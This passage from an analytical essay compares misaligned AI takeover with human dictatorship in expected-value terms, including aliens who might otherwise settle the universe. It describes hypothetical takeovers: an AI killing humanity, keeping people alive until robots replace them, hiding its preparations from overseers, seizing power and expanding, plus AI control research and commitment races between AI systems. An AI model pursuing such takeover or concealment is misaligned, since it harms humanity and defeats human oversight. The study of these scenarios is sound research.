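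Others have asked whether humans are better or worse than a typical civilization. Brian Tomasik, a writer on the reduction of suffering, thinks it plausible that humans are unusually compassionate, and notes that a successor species on Earth might resemble either bonobos or chimpanzees. But Tomasik adds that a civilization descended from humans may run more minds that we would recognize as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, who also writes about suffering, weighs humanity's growing moral concern for outsiders against factory farming, genocide and a level of planned aggression unique among primates. DiGiovanni concludes that no argument of this sort will be robust, because our sample contains only one species.

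If Tomasik's second point is right, unfamiliar values make both very good and very bad outcomes less likely. Aliens who care about things we find neither good nor bad would create fewer flourishing minds and fewer tormented ones. Their *a* would then be near 0, which is better than a human future full of suffering.

### Soares's ranking of outcomes

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, gave a far lower estimate of the value aliens would create. Soares sorted possible futures into seven grades: strong utopia, weak utopia, "pretty good", two middling grades that differ in whether the future contains much conscious experience, weak dystopia and strong dystopia. The table ranks those who might control the future by how well Soares expected them to do, from best to worst.

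| Who shapes the future | Soares's judgment |
|---|---|
| Humans with superintelligent AI that reliably does what they would ideally want | By far the best |
| Humans who never build superintelligence and whom no aliens disturb | Probably good in the end, but orders of magnitude worse than the first |
| A randomly chosen evolved alien species that gets what it would want on reflection | Probably much better than an empty universe, but perhaps orders of magnitude worse than the second |
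| A misaligned AI built by humans | By default, a wasteland without value |

Soares holds the third judgment with little confidence. But if "orders of magnitude" means at least a factor of a hundred, the judgment implies that even successful aliens would create at most 0.01 times as much value as humans, whereas Riché guesses they would create almost as much.

A large part of this gap comes from consciousness. Soares suspects that inner experience is an accident of how human minds evolved, and that a species could develop advanced science without it. Soares illustrates this with a time machine that tries a random sequence of actions and resets the universe unless a chosen result occurs, such as a universe full of paperclips. The only history that remains is one in which something overcomes every obstacle to building them. The machine steers the world as effectively as any planner without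 thinking or feeling anything.

Soares puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious, as opposed to few, at between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3, provided that the reasoning contains no huge mistake. Soares puts the chance of such a mistake at about one in four, and has no firm view on the question if there is one. If we treat the two possibilities as equally likely in that case, the overall chance that many species are conscious is between 31% and 38%. That is enough to lower *a* by about two-thirds if unconscious civilizations are worth nothing. It can't explain a hundredfold drop by itself, so most of the remaining drop has to come from conscious aliens wanting things that humans would find of little worth.

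The time machine shows that something can be powerful without being conscious, but not that evolution would often produce such things. Natural selection built human minds under pressures that Riché expects to be widespread, such as the need to predict what other group members will do, and nobody knows whether minds that evolve to meet those pressures also become conscious. Soares replies that our ignorance of how consciousness works is no reason to think it simple or common.

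Soares expects humanity to fail at aligning its AI, but his wild guess is that only a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves this way. Some may be smarter or better coordinated, and a species with a hive mind might feel no need to rush. If humanity never built superintelligence, Soares estimates that it would have a 50% chance of being overpowered by evolved aliens, a 30% chance of being overpowered by a misaligned AI that aliens had built, and a 20% chance of keeping control of its region. Misaligned AI would therefore account for three-eighths of the possible takeovers. Soares describes all these figures as rough and unstable.

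### Expected value and influence

One participant in Tremlett's symposium called the similarity claim implausible because people alive today have some control over what humans do in the future but none over what aliens do. The best futures are also far better than mediocre ones, so that control is very valuable.

Riché replied that the claim is about the expected value of each kind of civilization, not how much anyone can change it. If we know only that one civilization descends from humans and another from aliens, we can't say which will do better. Both sides can be right, because our ability to influence humanity's future doesn't by itself make that future more likely to go well than an alien one, and aliens may be able to influence theirs too. Riché agrees that this influence makes it more worthwhile to improve the human future than to wonder about the alien one.

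Another commenter sharpened the objection. Suppose that the human future is currently worth V, and that with a united effort people could raise it to V+ or lower it to V−. It is then unclear which of these values we should assign to the aliens, and choosing V looks arbitrary. Riché answered that the choice hardly matters as long as the values are within about 1% of one another, which is likely when nobody can foresee the effects of their actions. Riché added that the difference could become large for people who know much more about their effects, such as the operators who choose the values of the first superintelligent AI.

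This concession matters for comparing AI takeover with human rule because the comparison supposes that we know who won. We then know much more about Earth's future than that its civilization descends from humans, so uncertainty no longer keeps our expectations for humans and aliens as close together. The principle of mediocrity gives us reason to think that an average Earth resembles an average alien world, but not that an Earth ruled by a dictator does.

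The same applies even more clearly to AI. Riché said that releasing a misaligned AI would not be much like letting another civilization take over. Humanity and the aliens are like random draws from one pool of civilizations that might expand, and each has some chance of aligning its AI with good values. A misaligned AI comes from a civilization that has already failed to do so.

The symposium also considered who would benefit. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, holds that creating additional happy people does not by itself make the world better, although helping people who will exist anyway does. On this view, a vast human future loses most of its value. William MacAskill responded that almost anything we do changes which humans are born later, so it is hard to benefit particular future humans. Our actions today don't change who the aliens are, however, so leaving them resources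 would benefit specific individuals. People who share St Jules's view therefore have a reason to count benefits to aliens who would exist anyway, but not benefits to the additional generations that the extra resources would let them create.

### Averaging over aliens that fail

Aliens face the same dangers as humans. Some will lose control to an AI they built, and others will fall under a permanent despot. Either kind of regime might expand and take whatever Earth leaves unclaimed. So *a* is the average value of the regimes that would actually arrive, weighted by how much each would take, rather than the value of a flourishing alien civilization.

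Riché's figures already work this way. The 95% to 99% guess compares aliens with what humanity can expect to produce, failures included, rather than with a well-run human future. In one calculation, Riché gives humanity a 50% chance of aligning its AI and assumes that an aligned civilization always expands, while a misaligned AI expands half the time and produces nothing of value. If Earth's civilization does expand, the chance that it is aligned is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. If aliens produce 90% of the human average, *a* is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. A pessimistic version lowers humanity's chance of aligning its AI to 1%, which gives *a* = 0.018. Someone who accepts the similarity argument and expects humanity to fail should therefore expect little value from aliens, unless, like Soares, they have a reason to think that aliens will handle AI better.

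The average covers only civilizations that expand. If an AI destroys its makers and then runs down, or if a despot never leaves the home planet, that region has one fewer expanding civilization, which lowers *s* but doesn't change *a*. If a third of alien civilizations lose control to AI, as Soares guesses, and those AIs expand half as often as the other regimes, as Riché assumes, then AIs make up (1/6)/(2/3 + 1/6) = 20% of the regimes that expand.

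The comparison that matters is between this average and each of the two bad outcomes on Earth. Take the illustrative values used earlier, 0.1 for an AI takeover and 0.3 for a human ruler. Let alien AIs be worth 0.1 as well, and let them take 20% of the resources that aliens claim. Let despots take another 20% and well-run civilizations 60%. Call the value of a well-run alien civilization *w*, and suppose that an alien despot achieves 30% of it, as the human ruler does of a well-run human future. Then

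a = 0.6w + 0.2 × 0.3w + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66w + 0.02

| Value of a well-run alien civilization (*w*) | Average over all that expand (*a*) | Compared with Earth's two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.61 | better than both |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | better than the AI, worse than the ruler |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | worse than both |

With these numbers, aliens do better than the AI on average once *w* is above about 0.12, and better than the ruler once it is above about 0.42. The threshold is higher for the ruler because a human dictator may keep some human values, while aliens may have few of them even when all goes well for them. The share of alien AIs doesn't affect whether aliens do better than Earth's AI, since the example assumes that all misaligned AIs are worth the same. That depends on whether the *other* aliens, including despots, do better than an AI. On Soares's view they could, even with *w* as low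 as 0.01, because he expects the AI to produce nothing worthwhile.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ranked such outcomes in a comment on Tremlett's *Announcing* (2025), the notice for the debate week that included the symposium. From better to worse, Greenblatt listed a human dictator, human extinction that spares other primates, the destruction of all life on Earth, which leaves the stars to any aliens who come, misaligned AI takeover, and a destroyed Earth in a universe without aliens. Greenblatt later removed the ranking because readers could easily misinterpret it out of context.

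The ranking allows for the chance that aliens never arrive. In an accompanying example, Greenblatt gave aliens, or misaligned AIs they had created, about a 50% chance of settling most of the region open to Earth, and supposed that the aliens share our preferences substantially more than an AI from Earth would. If they arrive half the time, they have to create more than twice as much value as the AI per unit of resources for an empty Earth to rank above the AI. The dictator could still rank first even if the aliens would create somewhat more value per unit, because a dictator who expands is certain to use the resources.

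## When crowding out aliens changes the ranking

In an empty universe, a misaligned AI that covers the galaxies with worthless machinery is no worse than one that never leaves Earth. If aliens would have settled those galaxies and used them well, the AI that expands is much worse. Expansion by a human ruler also makes things worse if the ruler's empire is worth less than what aliens would have built. To compare AI takeover with human rule, we therefore have to guess how likely the AI and the human ruler are to expand, as well as what each would do with the space.

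### Riché's model

Riché built a simple model to find out which kinds of work on reducing risk look best once aliens count. Let S be the probability that Earth produces an expanding civilization, and P(A|S) the probability that such a civilization is aligned, meaning that it has good values. An aligned civilization that expands is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. If Earth produces no expanding civilization, aliens take most of what it would have had and create value C. The expected value of the future is then

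U = S·P(A|S) + (1 − S)·C

In the bookkeeping formula, C is *s·a*. Riché multiplies the earlier estimates of 84% for *s* and 90% for *a*, the aliens' relative value, to set C at 75% of what an expanding civilization from Earth would create on average. Riché treats C as fixed, assuming that nothing people do here changes how well aliens in our part of the universe handle their own AI.

In Riché's optimistic case, with a 50% chance of alignment, S is 0.75, P(A|S) is two-thirds and C is 0.5. These values give a total of 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. In the pessimistic case, with a 1% chance of alignment, S is about 0.5, P(A|S) is about 0.02 and C is about 0.015.

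Riché assigned misaligned AI a value of zero as a middle position, since some people expect such an AI to do some good and others expect it to do harm. But even an AI worth zero does net harm if it displaces aliens. In the optimistic case, an AI that expands takes space where aliens would have created 0.5. Riché describes letting a misaligned AI loose as "strongly negative". If every misaligned AI stayed home, the total would rise from 0.625 to 0.75 without humanity getting any better at alignment.

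Riché uses the model to compare four aims. Preventing extinction from nuclear war or engineered diseases raises S, and gains P(A|S) − C per unit of probability, because a civilization from Earth then replaces the aliens. Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding gains C. Making an expanding civilization more likely to be aligned gains 1. The fourth aim is to split effort equally between raising S and improving alignment, which Riché thinks is closest to what AI safety researchers do now.

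A probability near 0 or 1 is usually harder to shift than one near 0.5. To allow for this, Riché multiplies each gain by p(1 − p), where p is the probability targeted by the work. The table gives the results.

| Aim | Optimistic, no aliens | Optimistic, with aliens | Pessimistic, no aliens | Pessimistic, with aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Keep a misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.004 |
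| Improve alignment | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Split between extinction and alignment | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Without the adjustment, the four gains with aliens are 0.17, 0.50, 1 and 0.58 in the optimistic case, and 0.005, 0.015, 1 and 0.50 in the pessimistic case. In both cases, keeping a misaligned AI at home goes from worthless to several times as valuable as preventing extinction. Improving alignment remains the most valuable of the four.

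The pessimistic figures depend on Riché's assumption that aliens' prospects are tied to ours, which many pessimists would reject. Under this assumption, if humanity has a 1% chance of aligning its AI, aliens do about as badly and there is little reason to leave them room. That makes sense if alignment is hard for everyone, but someone might give humanity 1% because they think it is unusually reckless. If aliens had the optimistic 50% chance while humanity had 1%, C would be about 0.5 again. Keeping a misaligned AI at home would then score 0.12 in the table, over six times as much as improving alignment.

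Developers could pursue this aim by training AI systems from the start towards the goals they would want the systems to have if alignment failed, such as indifference to space. If the systems turned out to accept correction, developers could replace those goals later. Some existing safety research might work against this aim. AI control, which tries to stop possibly misaligned systems from doing damage, works best on weak early systems, which are also the least likely to reach other stars after destroying humanity. Riché thinks it pretty unlikely that this makes such research harmful overall.

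### Adding a human ruler

Riché's model has no human autocrat. Riché counts an AI that survives its own takeover as a case in which Earth avoided extinction, and a dictator would count the same way, but a dictator's future need not be worth either 1 or 0. The works named here don't extend the model to such a ruler, so what follows is illustrative arithmetic with the bookkeeping formula. Leaving out encounters and acausal effects, and writing H for the human ruler, the difference between the outcomes is

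V(H) − V(AI) = e_H·u_H − e_AI·u_AI − (e_H − e_AI)·s·a

If both winners have the same probability *e* of expanding, the value of what the aliens would do cancels, and the difference in expected value is e·(u_H − u_AI). Both takeovers might be terrible compared with leaving the universe to the aliens, but each displaces them equally, so the ranking is the same as in an empty universe.

Now suppose that the ruler is certain to expand, the AI has a 50% chance of expanding, the AI creates nothing of value, and aliens create 0.5 per unit of resources. Human rule scores u_H, and AI takeover scores 0.5 × *s* × 0.5, or a quarter of *s*, all of it from aliens who use the space if the AI doesn't expand. Human rule is better only if u_H is above 0.16 with Finnveden's estimate of 0.64 for *s*, or above 0.21 with Riché's 0.84. If *s* is 0, any positive u_H is enough.

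The table shows how these thresholds change with the AI's chance of expanding.

| Chance that the AI expands | u_H needed if s = 0 | if s = 0.64 | if s = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 |
| 90% | above 0 | above 0.03 | above 0.04 |
| 50% | above 0 | above 0.16 | above 0.21 |
| 10% | above 0 | above 0.29 | above 0.38 |

A ruler worth 0.3, as in earlier examples, ranks above an AI with a 50% chance of expanding, but when *s* is 0.84, the same ruler ranks below an AI with a 10% chance.

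The thresholds also shrink in proportion to *a*. If *a* is 0.018, as in Riché's pessimistic case, the threshold of 0.21 falls below 0.01. Someone who follows causal decision theory, rejects the self-indication assumption and accepts Finnveden's model has an *s* below 1%, which lowers the threshold to at most 0.0025. In either case, almost any ruler who preserves a little of what humans value is better than a worthless AI, whatever the chance that the AI expands into space.

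It helps to write the value of each winner another way:

V(X) = s·a + e·(u − s·a)

Expansion displaces value that aliens would otherwise create, so it improves the outcome only if *u* is greater than *s·a*. When both winners fall short of that, the better winner may be the one less likely to expand. If *s·a* is 0.42, a ruler whose use of the resources is worth 0.1 loses 0.32 by expanding, and an AI whose use is worth nothing loses 0.42. If the ruler is sure to expand, the AI is the better outcome as long as its chance of expanding is below 76%, even though the ruler would use the resources better.

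### Whether an AI would expand

An AI might fail to expand because it destroys humanity and then breaks down. A post by the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself. People run the power plants that supply its electricity. Its chips wear out in about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with much of the knowledge held only in engineers' heads. An AI might work all this out alone, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tried. If it practiced first, people would probably notice, because learning to make chips and run a power grid is harder to hide than lying about its goals. A commenter objected that the post exaggerates the obstacles because its author never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's side.

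How long this remains possible depends on when AI becomes self-sufficient, able to maintain and expand its own physical infrastructure without human labor. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, with a median of 50 years. Lee expects that at least a decade before self-sufficiency, an AI could in theory run a whole society if people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Cotra suggests that a few thousand such workers might be enough, alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

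An AI that took power at that stage and planned far ahead would have a good reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them, since it would lose almost nothing by expanding a few decades late. The AI systems most likely to destroy humanity and then fail are therefore those that don't plan so far ahead or don't care whether they survive. Riché notes that developers may deliberately train AI systems to place little value on their own survival. Wars between AI systems could also unfold in milliseconds, which might leave even very capable systems too little time to think.

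An AI that breaks down soon after destroying humanity has not kept its power, so strictly speaking it has not taken over. A comparison of only lasting takeovers should leave this case out, which raises the estimated chance that the AI expands. But people deciding which dangers to work on should include it, because much of the work that prevents AI takeovers would also prevent these failures.

A surviving AI might also have no use for other galaxies. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this is unlikely. An AI will probably have many goals, and it will expand if more resources could always advance even one of them. Even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could spend extra energy checking that the car was red and building defenses around it. It might also fortify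 its territory against aliens who could arrive millions of years later.

Physics limits how far such motives can take it. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) starts from the 16.6 billion light years that light leaving today can ever cover. A probe that travels a distance R at a fraction *v* of the speed of light uses up R/v of that distance, and a signal home uses another R. The farthest colony that can ever signal home is therefore 16.6·v/(1 + v) billion light years away, although probes can reach 16.6·v. Only 1/(1 + v)³ of the volume they reach lies within the signaling limit. That fraction is half at 26% of the speed of light and one-eighth near the speed of light.

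Colonies beyond the limit cannot send anything home, including materials, results of calculations or warnings. An alien fleet that set out from there after the probes arrived could never attack the home galaxy either. Olson concludes that an AI concerned only with its home would gain nothing from up to seven-eighths of the volume within its reach, and would presumably stop at the limit.

This gives aliens only limited protection. In Finnveden's simulation, an Earth-born civilization gets only about 5% of its reachable universe. At Finnveden's assumed travel speed of 80% of light speed, about 17% of the reachable volume lies within the signaling limit. If the 5% is roughly a sphere around Earth, all of it lies inside the limit, so an AI with purely local goals would still have a reason to take everything it could get before its neighbors did. The limit would restrain the AI mainly in emptier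 universes, where fewer aliens would use what it left.

Developers might try to make AI systems easier to satisfy. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training them to value additional resources much less as they gain more. In its main example, an AI with *w* dollars has a satisfaction of 1 − exp(−0.01*w*), which can never exceed 1. With $394, it has 98% of the maximum, so it would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the whole universe. The proposal is meant to let developers buy a misaligned AI's cooperation cheaply, but the AI would also have very little to gain from a second galaxy.

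The paper acknowledges that these systems would still prefer more resources to fewer, even if they gained very little from them. Once an AI has no opponents left, sending out probes may take almost none of its resources. Fear of aliens could also change how much it wants. If it expected a winner-take-all war, enlarging its fleet just enough to win would be worth a great deal, since a slightly smaller fleet would be nearly worthless.

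The method also creates a selection effect. It makes risky rebellion unattractive, so the AI systems that seize power anyway will often be those on which the training failed. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes one important exception, an AI so powerful that it is nearly certain to win. Such an AI might rebel even if the training worked, and the AI in power would then have modest wants.

### Whether a human ruler would expand

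A human ruler might fear space colonies more than want them. Robin Hanson argues in *Our Likely Future Filter*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the biggest remaining obstacle to reaching the stars is a stable world government that forbids anyone to leave. The strange and powerful descendants of free colonists might one day return to contest control of Earth. Hanson thinks it is very hard to let colonists go and still control them permanently, so a ban is the safer choice for a government that wants to last.

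*The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, also on Overcoming Bias, adds that colonies could undo what the government had achieved at home. If it had limited population growth or economic competition, colonists could abandon the limits and outgrow it. Their values could drift, and their independence would lower the status of the central rulers. The danger of meeting an expanding alien civilization in perhaps a billion years might matter little compared with these more immediate worries.

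Hanson expects the trend towards stronger central government to continue even if AI systems come to dominate society, so an AI might ban colonization too. But an AI that can send exact copies of itself has less reason to fear its colonies. A human ruler could send AI systems that are just as easy to copy and check, but they would have to stay loyal for millions of years. The more confident the ruler is in their loyalty, the less reason the ruler has to fear colonies. A ruler without that confidence might send machines only to bring resources back, which uses the resources less efficiently but still takes them from aliens.

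A ban also has to hold for an extremely long time. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson imagines a philosophy of no expansion that dominates for a thousand years, then loses favor just long enough for someone to launch a single self-copying probe. The universe eventually ends up the same as if nobody had ever held the philosophy. Human rulers may die, change their minds or have successors who disagree, and any of these events could end the ban. An AI that has no use for space and never changes its goals would be more likely to never expand.

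Olson suggests that opponents of expansion would do better to launch probes that occupy other worlds, use as few resources as possible and keep everyone else out. A fearful ruler who followed this advice would harm aliens more than one who banned travel. The ruler's empire would certainly expand but create almost nothing, so its value would be close to 0, whereas a ban would leave the aliens their full *s·a*.

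Other rulers would have strong reasons to expand into space. Expansion brings little material reward to anyone on Earth, since even a picture from the nearest large galaxy would take at least five million years to arrive, but it can offer glory or a sense of purpose. Olson imagines promising a backer that copies of them will be absolute rulers of countless worlds, and expects the first launch to come from a small, dogmatic group convinced it has a moral duty to claim the universe. Such a group might also be unusually willing to seize power on Earth. In that case, human rulers would be more likely to expand than ordinary people's ambitions would suggest.

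### Speed and reach

So far, each winner has either taken all the available resources or stayed home. But *e* can also stand for the share of those resources that a winner takes. The volume that probes can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so in an otherwise empty universe a ruler whose probes travel at 80% of light speed reaches about 70% as much as an AI whose probes travel at 90%. If the ruler is worth 0.3 per unit and *s·a* is 0.42, the slower expansion is better. The ruler contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the aliens add 0.3 × 0.42 ≈ 0.13, for a total of 0.34, compared with 0.3 if the ruler took everything.

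Small differences in speed matter most when two groups race for the same galaxies. Olson calculates that probes travelling at 51% of light speed would reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years before probes travelling at 50%, possibly enough time to take all of it. A group that launched centuries later with slightly faster probes could overtake the first, so any winner that wants the universe has a reason to stop everyone else on Earth from launching. This competition would also favor the fastest probes anyone could build. A ruler with a superintelligent and obedient AI could build the same probes as a misaligned AI, so a large and permanent gap in speed is unlikely.

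### A ruler who makes the universe worse

A human ruler's future could also be worse than nothing. In the Forethought essay, Davidson thinks an AI is less likely than a human ruler to be sadistic or vengeful. But Davidson also argues that much cruelty is a means of gaining or keeping power, so a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less use for it. This doesn't apply to a ruler who enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

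Suppose that such a ruler creates a value of −0.2 per unit of resources and the AI creates none. If the ruler is at least as likely to expand as the AI, the AI is the better outcome with or without aliens. If the AI is certain to expand and the ruler has only a 20% chance, aliens reverse the ranking. The AI scores 0 in either case. The ruler scores −0.04 in an empty universe, but −0.04 + 0.8 × 0.42, or about 0.30, when *s·a* is 0.42. The cruel ruler stays ahead as long as its chance of expanding is below about 68%.

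This calculation assumes that a ruler's cruelty is unrelated to the urge to expand. Suppose instead that half of all possible rulers would create 0.5 per unit but are content with Earth, and that the other half are fanatics who always expand and create −0.1. Only the fanatics use the resources of space, so human rule scores 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.16. A worthless AI with the same 50% chance of expanding scores higher, at 0.21. Using the average ruler's value of 0.2 would overstate the score for human rule as 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.31 and wrongly rank it above the AI.

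## How an AI or a human ruler would treat aliens it met

Crowding out affects aliens who would have arrived later, but an expanding winner may also reach places where life already exists. The M term in the bookkeeping formula is the winner's net effect on the life it meets. What the winner could gain depends on whether it meets microbes, a civilization too weak to resist, or an expanding civilization as strong as itself.

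### Simple life

Microbes were the only life on Earth for most of its history, so a winner would probably find simple life most often. The winner could take the planet apart for materials, or leave it alone and build collectors around its star, which would block the planet's light and kill nearly everything on it. Microbes have nothing to trade, and even a curious winner might need to survey them thoroughly only once.

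Preserving aliens would take very little of the winner's resources. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom 2024) cites a simulation in which 0.3% of the Milky Way's stars have a habitable planet that doesn't keep one side permanently turned towards its star. If every such planet had life and the winner left all their systems alone, it would lose 0.3% of its stars. It could instead use the stars but leave the planets the light that reaches them. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the winner would give up around a trillionth of its starlight.

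The fate of microbes hardly affects the comparison, however. They presumably feel nothing, and the aliens' share, *s·a*, already includes any expanding civilization that might have descended from them. Animals can suffer and enjoy life, but a planet of wild animals is still a tiny part of a galaxy.

### Civilizations too weak to resist

A civilization like ours could not stop an AI or human ruler that already held thousands of galaxies, but the ruler would lose little by sparing it. In Finnveden's simulation, an Earth-born civilization gets about 5% of its reachable universe, or at least 5 × 10¹⁹ stars. It could leave 50 billion solar systems to their inhabitants by giving up a billionth of those stars.

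An AI or human ruler could prevent a weak alien civilization from becoming a rival by either destroying it or monitoring it. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals, suggests that an AI could use few resources to build a surveillance system that stopped humans from competing with it and barely interfered with their happiness. The same should be true of a system for monitoring aliens. A ruler that cared even slightly about the aliens would therefore have little reason to destroy them. A ruler that didn't care about them would gain almost nothing by destroying them, but would have no reason to give up that small gain unless they had something to offer.

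Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models when a superintelligence would trade with a weaker party and when it would steal instead. The weaker party in the paper is humanity, but the model applies equally well to aliens. The superintelligence wants a material that the weaker party produces, such as zinc, and cares nothing for the weaker party itself. Thompson considers four situations, each worse for the weaker party than the one before.

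| Situation of the weaker party | What the superintelligence does | When |
|---|---|---|
| It can punish theft | Trades | Punishing theft costs less than putting up with it |
| It can flee to a rival superintelligence | Takes only part of the output | The superintelligence is patient enough |
| It is trapped | Taxes the output | The superintelligence is patient enough |
| The superintelligence has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance for future output | The output is worth the wait |

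Suppose the weaker party is trapped. Seizing everything yields S now but only *s* in each later period, because the victims no longer have much reason to produce. A moderate tax yields T in every period. Let δ be the present value of one unit received next period. Taxing is better when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, *s* is 1 and T is 4, the superintelligence taxes as long as δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. In the last situation, the weaker party produces only enough to live on unless it is paid first, because the superintelligence cannot steal what has not been produced. Thompson concludes that total plunder occurs only if the victims can neither punish theft nor leave, and the superintelligence is impatient.

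Weak aliens could neither punish a winner from Earth nor outrun it, so their treatment would depend on how patient it was. In the model, this favors AI takeover because a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan, while a human ruler will die unless medicine or uploading prevents it. But a human ruler who expects to live for millions of years, or who cares about a dynasty, could be just as patient.

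The model also assumes that what the weaker party produces is worth having. Thompson defends this by appealing to comparative advantage. Even a superintelligence that is better at everything gains by leaving mundane work to others, because its time is worth more elsewhere. But a winner that controls the planet can replace the inhabitants with its own machines. Suppose the machines yield 6 in each later period, compared with a tax of 4. Seizing the planet is then better both now and later, so the inequality fails however patient the winner is. Thompson suggests that if a superintelligence didn't need humans' output, they could bribe it to limit the damage it did to them. Aliens could do that only if they had something else the winner wanted. Their culture or scientific history might qualify, though the winner could copy those once and keep the copy.

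### Why equals have reason to settle

A power that controls Earth has no rivals there, but it could still meet equals where its territory borders another expanding civilization's. Each side could stop at the border and ignore the other, trade knowledge or materials, or try to conquer the other's territory.

Suppose the two sides dispute 100 galaxies. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 galaxies by fighting. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 galaxies to the stronger and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker, so both do better with any division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70. Conquest may also be very hard. If settled star systems are as easy to defend as *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests, the two sides would mostly dispute space neither has settled.

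The ruler and the aliens could avoid war even over something they couldn't divide. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a solution from the political scientist Robert Powell. The two sides run a simulation of the war that they both trust, and the simulated winner takes the whole prize. If the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning and the weaker side 40%, those are also their chances of getting the prize, and neither suffers the damage of a real war.

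Diminishing returns make settlement even more attractive. Suppose each side's satisfaction is the square root of the number of galaxies it gets. A 60% chance of winning 100 galaxies gives the stronger side an average satisfaction of 6, the same as 36 galaxies for certain. The weaker side's 40% chance is worth the same to it as 16 galaxies for certain. Even if war destroyed nothing, both sides would prefer any division that gave the stronger side between 36 and 84 galaxies. This assumes that the 100 galaxies are all they have. For civilizations that already hold a million galaxies each, each of the next 100 adds about the same satisfaction, so the effect nearly disappears.

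Vallstrom argues more broadly that diminishing returns lead to cooperation. A forager who has found more than enough food loses little by sharing with one who found none, and may survive a later bad day because the other returns the favor. People's life satisfaction likewise rises only with the logarithm of their income. Vallstrom therefore expects old societies and the AI systems that replace them to be considerate and to see no point in colonizing whole galaxies. They would probably help another old society or AI that asked, if helping required little of them, but would not try to right every wrong in the universe.

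Vallstrom's evidence from people is mixed. Wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But in experiments where one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, people give a smaller share as the sum grows, and in some experiments they lie more readily as the reward for lying rises. The argument also assumes that the winner went through something like evolution among partners who could refuse to cooperate with it, and that it values each additional galaxy less than the last. An AI that seized power in a few years and wants as many paperclips as possible, for example, would meet neither assumption.

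### Why bargaining can still fail

Parties can fail to reach a settlement even when one exists. Clifton takes the most plausible causes of war between rational parties from the political scientist James Fearon. Either the parties have different information about their chances and reasons to mislead each other, or they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

Suppose both civilizations in the example have secret weapons, and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each will accept a settlement only if it gets at least 70 galaxies minus its expected losses from fighting. If those losses are worth 10 galaxies, each demands at least 60, which adds up to 120 out of 100. A settlement can satisfy both only if each expects fighting to lose it at least 20. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved a general version of this result, which Clifton describes. Under certain conditions, a peaceful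 settlement exists only if the losses from war are large enough, because the settlement has to satisfy each side even when that side is as strong as it could possibly be. Showing the other side the weapons might correct its estimate, but could also help it defend against them.

Two civilizations may also fight because they can't trust each other. If one will be much stronger in a million years, the other may prefer to fight now, since it has little reason to trust a promise not to exploit that advantage if nobody can enforce it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that such commitment problems and unequal information are both especially likely between AI and humans, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two analyze information differently. Two civilizations with separate origins could misread each other at least as badly. Having AI run both would not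 be enough to remove the danger, since *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond 2025) lists the same two problems among the sources of danger between AI systems.

AI systems might solve the trust problem by letting each other read their code. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both sides submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching. But civilizations that have never met are unlikely to write identical programs, and each would need to verify that the code it reads controls the other's fleet.

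The ability to make binding promises also creates a danger. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Clifton's version, each gets a payoff of 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. If neither can commit, and each chooses at random with odds that make swerving and driving straight equally good for the other, each drives straight 10% of the time and they crash 1% of the time.

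Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences have a strong reason to commit early. Such agents give in to credible threats and readily threaten others who might give in, so whoever commits first can largely dictate what the other does. An agent commits first if it does so before learning what the other has committed to, even if the other committed at an earlier time. Two civilizations could therefore race long before they meet. In one example, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then change themselves so that they will severely punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of bullying, and when they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

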